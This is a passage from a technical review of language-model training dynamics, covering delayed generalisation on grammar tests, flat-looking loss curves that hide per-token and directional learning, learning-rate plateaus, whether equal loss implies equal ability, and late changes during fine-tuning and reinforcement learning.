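Muckatira and colleagues tried to restore the distinction between training and unseen examples by searching the training text. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with one grammatical sentence each, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

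They extracted the shortest phrases containing the contrast and its context from each pair, in this case "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They used three random seeds for the 60-million-weight model.

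BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs, each about one grammatical phenomenon. The researchers left out sets that the models learned too early or too late to measure a delay, and sets without a suitable phrase or enough exposed pairs, which left six. For each of the six, they found the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs and the first at which it reached 80% on the unexposed pairs.

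The unexposed pairs came later in five of the six sets, usually by 300 to 600 steps. Muckatira and colleagues checked whether the sizes of the two groups caused the lag by reassigning the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the sizes the same. In those five sets, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two seeds. The sixth set, a second test of agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, had no lag with any seed.

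This is a more careful comparison than the one in the OLMoE study, because both groups contain the same kind of question and the models needed no fine-tuning. The random splits also provide a baseline for the lag. But word frequency could still explain the lag. A phrase that appears in about 200 million tokens probably contains common words, and a model learns common words first. The random splits don't control for this, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A split that matched the groups for word frequency would show whether seeing the exact phrase matters.

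The exposed group also has a timing problem. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase occurs at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have got the pair right before it was trained on the phrase. Researchers who recorded when each phrase first occurred could measure accuracy just before and just after that step.

None of this happened after convergence. In the 60-million-parameter model, the training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, when the experiment ended. The 80% threshold is also well below the perfect fit to the exposed pairs that a network reaches before it groks.

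The lag doesn't require a sudden change either. Gradual learning can produce a delay in crossing a threshold, as in Levi and colleagues' linear model. Muckatira and colleagues also measured how much higher the log-probability of the grammatical sentence was than that of the ungrammatical one. For the set that includes "this sketch", this margin averaged −1.61 at step 300, −0.82 at step 400 and +0.23 at step 500, and reached +3.12 by the end. Two groups whose margins rise steadily at slightly different times will cross 80% accuracy at different checkpoints.

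On most sets, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on unexposed pairs before the 130-million-parameter model did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less room to memorise, so it has to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the larger model with half the learning rate, which could also have slowed it down.

### How the models represented the grammar

The models did reorganise during these steps. By the time accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80%, the share of one head's attention that went from a noun like "sketch" back to "this" had risen by roughly 0.8 on average. For other phenomena, the largest increases were in different heads, usually in later layers. One would expect these changes as a model starts to use the word that determines the correct form, but the researchers didn't remove the heads to test whether the model needed them.

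They also subtracted the final-layer vector of each ungrammatical sentence from that of its grammatical partner. The average difference for exposed pairs became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs, but it stayed close to chance on one of the two subject–verb agreement sets. The effective rank of the difference vectors rose in all five sets.

This rise is consistent with the late compression in Pythia and OLMo-2, because that compression followed a long expansion and the 2,000 steps here are the beginning of training.

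The two studies also use different formulas. Muckatira and colleagues calculate effective rank from the singular values, while the variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance have an effective rank of 1.38 by variance and 1.75 by singular values, so the numbers from the two studies aren't comparable.

The rise in rank is also hard to interpret. The researchers subtracted the average difference vector, the part that all pairs share, before calculating the rank, so the rank reflects only how the pairs differ from one another. A higher rank could mean that the model represents the grammatical contrast in more directions, as they suggest, or that it has learned more about the individual nouns and verbs.

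Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking. It resembles grokking in one respect, because the models at first handled grammar better in phrases that occur in their training text than in other phrases, and only later handled both equally well. This supports the idea that different abilities generalise at different times, which the average loss doesn't reveal. It isn't evidence about what a model does once its loss has converged.

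### Number features learned from ordinary text

Some of the well-known features of networks that grok also develop in ordinary pretraining. A network that groks modular addition represents numbers as positions on a circle. Fu and colleagues found similar periodic features in the number embeddings of a transformer trained on ordinary text, which is not a small set of problems that the model could memorise first.

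By the end of that training, a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its embedding with a score of 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score for whether the number was odd or even was 96. Fu and colleagues then trained new transformers on altered text to find out where the features came from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the probes fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between documents, the scores dropped substantially. Cutting the text into very short windows or allowing only one or two numbers in each training sequence also lowered the scores.

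These experiments suggest why such features might form before the loss is flat. The model learns them from the words and other numbers around each number, which are in the text from the first training step. A better representation of numbers immediately improves its predictions on new passages. In modular addition, by contrast, a network trained on a small table can bring its loss almost to zero by memorising, and a better representation then improves its results on the training problems very little.

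The comparison is inexact because the features in ordinary text concern remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the model doesn't have to add anything. It also covers only one kind of feature, in the first layer of a model with about 300 million weights. Other abilities may appear abruptly, as copying does. But the comparison suggests that the long delay in modular addition may depend on the small, repeated training set as well as on what the network has to learn.

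## What averaged loss curves and plateaus hide

When a language model trains on ordinary text, its loss has usually not strictly converged, even if the curve looks flat. Some plateaus end in a sudden drop, which means the model still had a lot to learn while its loss was flat.

### A falling loss that looks flat

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, fitted a simple formula to the loss curves of language models of different sizes. After an abrupt slowdown early in training, the loss at step T is roughly

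$$L(T) = L_d\,\Big(\frac{t_d}{T}\Big)^{r}$$

where t_d is the step at which the slowdown happens, L_d is the loss at that step and r is a constant. This is a power law, so every doubling of the number of steps multiplies the loss by the same factor. For OLMo-7B, a larger relative of OLMo-1B, the slowdown came at about step 4,600 with a loss of 2.64, and r is 0.053. Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 3.6%.

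On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that never levels off. On ordinary axes it looks flat, because each doubling of the step count takes twice as many steps as the last. By the formula, the loss falls by about 0.13 per 10,000 steps at step 10,000, but by only 0.002 per 10,000 steps at step 600,000, near the final loss of 2.03. The second half of those 600,000 steps still lowers the loss by about 0.076.

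The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and the loss on ordinary text has a floor above zero. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent this floor. But they estimate the constant by extrapolating the curve, so it can't confirm that a particular run has reached the floor.

### Tokens that improve at different times

Suppose the loss on 1% of tokens falls by 2 nats each (nats are the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The model then gives each of these tokens about 7.4 times its previous probability, for example 0.74 instead of 0.10, but the average loss falls by only 0.02. Near the end of the OLMo-7B run, a fall of 0.02 takes about 110,000 steps. If the improvements were spread over those steps, the curve would look the same as if every token had slowly improved by 0.02.

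To find out which of these happens, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the losses of individual tokens in a fixed set of held-out text. This is a finer division than the passages in the OLMoE study. Their main model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, without lowering the learning rate at the end. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

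$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\big]$$

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the loss starts on one plateau, drops by Δ and ends on another. The drop is half complete at step τ, called the token's learning time. A larger λ makes the drop more abrupt.

Most of the difference between tokens was in when they dropped. Once the researchers lined up the drops, their average shapes were similar for tokens learned early and late. The slope of the overall loss curve then depends mainly on how many tokens are dropping at each point:

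$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the average slope of a drop. If a tenth as many tokens drop around step 200,000 as around step 20,000, the average loss falls a tenth as fast, even though each drop is as large as before. A nearly flat curve late in training can therefore mean that large improvements have become rare, not that the remaining improvements are small.

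They released the loss curves of a million tokens. In the examples they compared across three runs, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time whatever the random seed, so when a model learns a token depends on more than chance. Loss dropped earlier on common tokens than on rare ones, and earlier on ordinary web text than on code and reasoning.

Loss also dropped later on tokens that need more context. For each token, the researchers measured how much preceding text the model needed to recover 90% of its full performance. Average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. This is more direct evidence than Li and colleagues' results on trivia questions that models learn longer dependencies later. However, rarity could explain part of the trend if tokens that need long contexts also tend to be rare.

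The fits make the drops look tidier than they are. An S-shaped curve allows only one main drop per token, and using it for every token may make their shapes look more alike. The model never learned some tokens, and it got worse at others, so the researchers also allowed the fitted curves to rise. When they broke the results down by type of text, the median drop was about 0.8 nats, which slightly more than doubles a token's probability. Many of these "learning events" are therefore modest improvements rather than the model learning to predict a token it couldn't predict before.

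Experiments that changed the training data provide stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law, while the model learned the shorter expressions before the longer ones. They also took the step-2,000 checkpoint of a model trained on real text and gave it more of the passages containing tokens whose loss would normally drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its validation loss then fell about 11% faster.

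These results support the view that abilities which seem to appear after convergence often appear while the loss is still falling, but on too few tokens to be obvious in the average. The results only measure predictions, though, so we can't tell from a sudden drop in one token's loss whether the model reorganised its representations or gradually strengthened something it was already computing.

### Changes along separate directions in the weights

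The loss on a single token can also hide changes. If the weights move in one direction that lowers the token's loss by 0.3 and in another that raises it by 0.3, the loss stays the same. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated these effects with a method called POLCA. For each example x and each direction b, it estimates how much a change in the weights, from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, changed the loss:

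$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. The full method adds a small correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

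One test of POLCA used a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by place (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones) and did not separate digits that required carrying a 1 from those that didn't. At most 51% of the digits in any of these groups involved a carry, whereas POLCA found a group in which 97% did.

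The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000 of 10,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a group's breakthrough hidden if it comes after this point, on average, across the group's examples. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA groups but in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The figure was 3.1% with random directions, so the result depends on choosing directions that matter for the model.

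This is good evidence that a flat average can hide organised change, but the method is biased towards finding improvements. It discards directions along which the average loss rose, then, for each remaining direction, discards the examples whose loss rose along it. On average, the second step removed about 2,360 of the 5,000 digits. The definition of a breakthrough also sets no minimum size. As printed, the formula finds where a fall levels off most sharply, so it could count a drop that started before step 1,000. A breakthrough along one direction also may not improve the model's answers if changes along other directions cancel it.

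Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a language model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Movement along another direction lowered the loss on one group and raised it on another, although the improvements were generally larger. One of these groups contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list.

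### Gains that other losses cancel

Opposing changes like these can slow down the whole run. Mircea and colleagues measured how much the changes in different tokens' losses cancel one another:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\big|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\big|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where Δℓᵢ is the change in token i's loss between two checkpoints. If every token improves, D is 0. If one token's loss falls by 0.50 and another's rises by 0.45, D is about 0.95.

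The average loss changes by M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the tokens' loss changes in either direction, and D is the fraction of M that cancels because some tokens improve while others get worse. During the early slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.50, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, and D rose from 0.50 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of ten. Together, they reduced the change in average loss from 0.375 to 0.025, even though the loss on individual tokens was still changing by about half a nat on average.

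Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and trace it mainly to gradients that pull the weights in opposite directions for different tokens. They found the slowdown in models with 14 to 472 million weights, and in OLMo models with one and seven billion. Larger models slowed down at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards. Each doubling of training after the slowdown cut the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 3.6% in OLMo-7B. They suggest that a larger model has more directions in which it can improve on many tokens at once.

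Gradients for individual tokens also cancel at the loss floor, as in the example of "sugar" and "honey", so cancellation alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has finished learning. Here, the model hadn't converged at the slowdown, because the average loss kept falling long afterward.

Some of the cancelled changes are probably noise. D was lower when the researchers compared checkpoints further apart, as one would expect if many tokens' losses fluctuate without lasting change. Such noise may also explain how most changes could cancel in this study while Wang and colleagues found one main drop per token. A token's loss can fluctuate over short periods and still have a single large drop over the whole run.

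### Plateaus caused by a high learning rate

Developers can also create a plateau with their choice of learning rate. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, they raise the learning rate at the start, keep it high for most of the run and lower it quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly while the learning rate is high, then drops sharply when they lower the rate. The final model is often better than one trained with a rate that declined throughout, even though its loss was higher for most of the run.

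Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the steep sides of the valley, which raises the loss, but it also carries them downstream faster. For plain SGD in a simplified valley with a straight river, they proved that the expected loss after k steps at learning rate η is roughly

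$$L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + c\,\eta$$

where L_river is the loss at the bottom of the valley and c depends on the noise in the gradients. Unlike the valley in the drift theorem, whose bottom is level, the river runs downhill, so the model is still improving its predictions as it moves along.

Suppose bouncing adds 0.10 to the loss at the high learning rate, and the river falls by 0.02 every 10,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth quickly removes 0.09 of the added loss, but it also slows the model's progress downstream to 0.002 every 10,000 steps. Someone looking at the curve would see most of the improvement in the short final phase, although the longer phase before it moved the model farther downstream.

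To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text. They kept the learning rate high and took checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens. When they mixed the weights of the two checkpoints in different proportions, the mixtures had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as would be expected if the checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley. When they repeated the last five billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the loss instead fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

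Only part of the drop in loss after the learning rate is lowered reflects earlier progress. The loss first falls because the weights bounce around less, which reveals that progress, but the model also makes new progress during the decay. A better test of earlier progress is to lower the rate at several points in a run. Wen and colleagues did this after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens in models with up to 1.2 billion weights, raising the rate again after the first two. Each time, the loss was at most 0.006 above that of a separate run planned for that length. The model could hardly have come so close to those runs if it had learned little during the long stretches at a high learning rate.

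They also suggest why the valley has steep sides, using an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the minimum, the trace of the Hessian for one city's loss is

$$U = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

where P_j is the probability of name j. If 98% of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, U is about 0.04. If ten names are equally common, U is 0.9. The loss is therefore flatter for predictable names and steeper for unpredictable ones, which need smaller steps to get the probabilities right.

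When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, lowering the learning rate helped more in cities with less predictable names (a rank correlation of 0.39). The model with the constant learning rate was slightly better on the most predictable names. So a model trained at a high learning rate may keep learning facts while still estimating probabilities poorly where several continuations are possible. If so, the average loss on real text would be an unreliable measure of how well the model has learned either the facts or the probabilities.

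The learning rate also affects how to interpret a loss close to a known floor. Liu and colleagues kept the rate constant after warmup, so some of their models' small remaining loss may have come from the weights bouncing around a minimum rather than from gaps in what the models had learned about the grammar.

### Features that form before a sudden drop

When small transformers are trained on algorithmic tasks, the loss sometimes plateaus for a long time and then drops abruptly, even with a constant learning rate. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Given 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, it had to copy the first number and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new examples, so the network couldn't memorise a fixed set, and its training loss was essentially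 the same as its test loss, unlike in grokking.

The network soon learned to copy the first answer but got most of the others wrong. It also began to repeat itself within about 50 steps. About 80% of its answers matched the next one, and the vectors for different answers pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present at the start, so training produced them.

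Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the network was learning which numbers to attend to. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of its attention on the numbers needed for each answer rose gradually during this plateau, before the loss dropped. Repetition and the similarity between vectors declined over the same period.

They then changed the attention to test whether it was holding the network back. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, the network learned sooner and the similarity between its vectors peaked at about 0.6. Reducing the attention on those positions prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the final embeddings and attention weights, it learned the rest without a significant plateau. Giving it the final MLP weights or embeddings without the attention weights made little difference. These results are strong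 evidence that the network was making necessary progress before its loss fell.

*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a similar process in a model that fills in missing numbers in a matrix. Before the loss drops, the model copies the numbers it can see without using attention. The drop comes largely from learning the right attention patterns. When the researchers trained one part of the model at a time, with the other parts set to their final values, the MLPs and token embeddings learned without a plateau, while the positional embeddings had the longest plateau.

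Other features can also form during a plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks and found that validation loss barely improved over large ranges of compute before suddenly falling. Probes detected "quiet features" that the models learned while the loss was flat, and "loud features" that appeared when it dropped. Disrupting a single learned feature could severely reduce performance, so at least some of the features are necessary for the task. But a feature that is necessary in the trained model may have had little effect on the model's answers when it first formed.

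None of these models had finished learning when its loss was flat. In Gopalani and Hu's task, the input numbers determine every answer, so the lowest possible loss on the answers is zero. Guessing at random among 17 values gives a loss of about 2.8 nats per answer, so the loss is still far above zero on a plateau where the network gets most answers wrong. These experiments are a good reason not to treat a flat curve as proof of convergence, but they don't show what happens to a model that has no better predictions left to learn.

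Gopalani and Hu also report repetition and similar vectors early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, which fits the early collapse that Li and colleagues found. At this stage, most of the drop in loss on rarer tokens and longer contexts has yet to happen.

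## Whether equal loss means equal ability, before and after fine-tuning

If a model's loss determined everything it could do, a model whose loss had truly plateaued would gain no new abilities, even if its weights kept changing. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing models that reached the same loss in different ways. Within one family of models, loss predicts benchmark scores well, but it is worse at predicting how a model will perform after further training.

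### Models of different sizes at the same perplexity

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. All the models used the same tokeniser and the same 300 billion tokens of training data. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08.

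The researchers tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two solved examples in each prompt. Larger models did better after the same number of training tokens. But when the researchers plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped, meaning that models with the same perplexity scored about the same regardless of size.

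Predictions for individual tokens followed the same pattern. The 1.3-billion-weight model had stopped improving on some tokens after 10% of its training, mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, and larger models had stopped improving on them too. On some other tokens, small models got worse as training continued, while larger models got worse and then recovered. These categories covered only about 60% of tokens, because predictions for the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

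Xia and colleagues also found an exception. They generated text from the tokens that the 125-million-weight model favoured most strongly relative to the 30-billion-weight model. The resulting sentences were grammatical but implausible. Early in training, models of every size got better at predicting such text, but the larger ones later got worse. Performance on this text followed validation perplexity less closely than other measures did. The researchers concluded that models with the same perplexity don't have exactly the same distribution.

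### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In 2022, researchers usually described sudden gains in terms of model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in those with lower loss.

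Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each of the 12 datasets, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. Most scores improved from the start, but on two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics word problems, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

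This can explain why an ability seems to depend on size. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss of a model with N weights roughly follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \Big(\frac{N_0}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the model needs at least N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) weights. With α at 0.1, for example, a threshold half as far above L∞ would require a model about 1,000 times larger.

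Scoring by accuracy can also make a gradual improvement look sudden, as it can in grokking. Du and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. On the exam questions, models did no better than this until they reached the same threshold. Xia and colleagues found that even on tasks where performance jumped between the final models, it improved smoothly during training. The two studies disagree about how suddenly abilities appear, but both find that loss predicts performance better than model size does.

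Du and colleagues found correlations between loss and task performance as strong as −0.996, but much of that could arise because both improve over training. Models of different sizes also fall on nearly the same curves of performance against loss, which is better evidence. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and let each one finish its own learning rate schedule. The results again fell on nearly the same curves, so the agreement doesn't depend on comparing models partway through a run, when a high learning rate can inflate the loss.

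But overlap on a plot that covers most of training doesn't rule out small differences at equal loss. Liu and colleagues' grammar-trained transformer gained 1.6 percentage points after its loss levelled off, and the scatter in such a plot could easily hide a difference that small. Du and colleagues also point out that the earlier work applies at the minimum loss, and that large language models are usually far from it. They add that their own tests used prompts without fine-tuning.

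More recent work suggests that models with different architectures share this order of learning. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other kinds of language model. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour. Over training, all the models came to follow n-gram statistics for longer and longer sequences. These results support Xia and colleagues' account of prediction, but they don't show that the models would respond the same way to fine-tuning.

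### Lower loss and lower scores

When two models have different shapes, the one with lower loss can score worse on benchmarks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers of width 2,048 and the other with 256 layers of width 1,024. The number of weights in a transformer's layers grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared, so the two were about the same size. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but slightly worse benchmark scores. One pair of models with a slight difference in scores is limited evidence, but it shows why Du and colleagues restricted their claim to a fixed architecture.

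A model with higher pretraining loss can also do better after fine-tuning when only the training settings differ. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2-1B with the same size and the same number of tokens per weight, but different strengths of weight decay. The validation loss was 2.6088 with weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1. A developer who chose among these models by pretraining loss would have picked the wrong one for fine-tuning, although lower loss still tended to go with better results overall.

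A benchmark can't show whether pretraining loss matters if pretraining makes no visible difference to its scores. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports that pretrained models with 16 million weights had clearly different perplexities but scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a set of language tests, after full fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from random weights, without pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6.

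Loss on the fine-tuning data can be a better guide to the quality of a fine-tuned model. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), lower validation loss went with higher judged quality among runs that shared a base model, dataset and recipe. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, so in some groups loss left most of the ranking unexplained. The researchers tested whether flatness could explain the rest. Raising the ratio of learning rate to batch size made the models flatter, as the theory of implicit bias predicts, but among models with the same loss, the flatter ones weren't reliably better. This counts against using flatness to choose between fine-tuned models, but the experiments didn't test whether flatness matters in pretraining close to the loss floor.

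### Pretraining for longer and fine-tuning worse

Pretraining for longer can improve a model while making the fine-tuned version worse. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by about 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed similarly to a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

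They averaged three fine-tuning runs and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, so the drop doesn't come from using a rate that suited only the earlier checkpoints. The effect depended on the task. When they fine-tuned the models to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with more pretraining, but the models forgot more of what they could do before.

OLMo-7B showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough relative to its size. These checkpoints don't show whether more training would cause the same problem.

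The learning rate was falling during the OLMo-1B run, which could also have affected how well the checkpoints adapted. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the altered model's perplexity first fell and then rose as the amount of pretraining increased.

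Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and choosing the best rate for each model helped only in some cases. Even with the best rate, very long pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-weight model's performance on two of the six fine-tuning tasks. It also eventually worsened the model's predictions of the original web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

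### Late features and fragile weights

Springer and colleagues explain this with a network of two linear layers that has to learn a d-by-d matrix. Starting from small weights, it learns the matrix one feature at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². But it also requires larger weights in both layers, which amplify any noise in the other layer. If the noise has variance γ², learning the feature changes the error of the noisy network by

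$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)$$

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's error by 3. Learning a later feature of strength 0.2 lowers the error without noise by 0.04 but adds 0.10 to the damage from noise, so the noisy network's error rises by 0.06. The network was still learning something real about its data, but the later feature was too weak for its benefit to outweigh the added damage from the change to the weights.

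They prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a matrix with the same directions but sufficiently different strengths. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the damage, but the network also learns the new task less well.

Sensitivity to noise is closely related to flatness, so a model that is more easily damaged by noise is probably at a sharper point. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend, towards flatter solutions, after their models' loss levelled off near its floor. The linear network suggests that both could happen because a model still learning weak features becomes more sensitive with each one, while a model with almost nothing left to learn can drift towards flatter solutions. Springer and colleagues also argue that the findings don't conflict, because pretraining on web text rarely converges.

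Repeated fine-tuning may also make models harder to adapt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report this in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, but their stage-by-stage results come from a single sequence and have no error bars.

### Reinforcement learning from one example

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the more successful ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way on a single mathematics problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

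One training problem was about the force of wind on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the final cube root. Its accuracy on this problem levelled off before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With another problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's answers to the wind problem became a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate.

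Here "saturated" refers to accuracy on one problem, and there was still a signal to learn from. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the algorithm gave answer i an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight are correct, none is better than average and this part of the loss has no effect. But each training step used 128 copies of the problem. At 99% accuracy, about ten of these groups would still contain a wrong answer, and those groups would continue to change the weights.

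The training objective also rewarded entropy, which encourages the model to vary its answers. Without the entropy term, average performance improved little after step 150. Adding the term raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied answers during training added another 0.8. The late improvement therefore depended on the entropy term, which continued to affect training after the model had learned to solve the problem.

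Wang and colleagues distinguish this from grokking because removing weight decay made almost no difference. This distinction is weak, since small networks can also grok without weight decay. More importantly, the model could already do a lot of mathematics before this training began. Even training on the entropy term alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 accuracy to 63.4%. For some training problems, much of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers. The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average across six benchmarks rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on the wind problem.

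*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. These studies show that a model's performance can keep improving after it has mastered its training example. But they measured the model's answers rather than its representations, so it may have become better at using abilities it already had.

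### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

The strongest evidence that representations change late in fine-tuning comes from a model trained on an artificial language. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, generated sequences of 16 tokens from a tree with four levels of rules. Each symbol had six rules, each expanding it into a different pair of symbols on the level below. They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this language, then deleted half of each symbol's rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining ones.

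The transformer soon stopped using the deleted rules when it generated text. The lowest-level rules disappeared first, and the time for rules at level ℓ to disappear was roughly proportional to m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept per symbol, the highest-level rules took about five times as long to disappear as the lowest-level ones.

Yet the transformer could still interpret symbol pairs produced by the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues took sequences made with the remaining rules and replaced one pair of symbols with a deleted pair that had the same meaning. The transformer represented both versions in nearly the same way long after it stopped generating the deleted pairs. It could also still use deleted rules earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

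They also trained a linear probe to identify the hidden symbol, using only sequences that used the remaining rules, and tested it on sequences that used a deleted rule. Its accuracy eventually fell as well. The researchers fitted a new probe at every checkpoint, so a rotation of the whole representation can't explain the fall.

By then, the loss on the fine-tuning data had settled near its known floor. It could stay there because the deleted rules no longer appeared in the training data. The experiment is therefore unusually direct evidence that a model can reorganise after its loss converges, though this model was losing an ability rather than gaining one.

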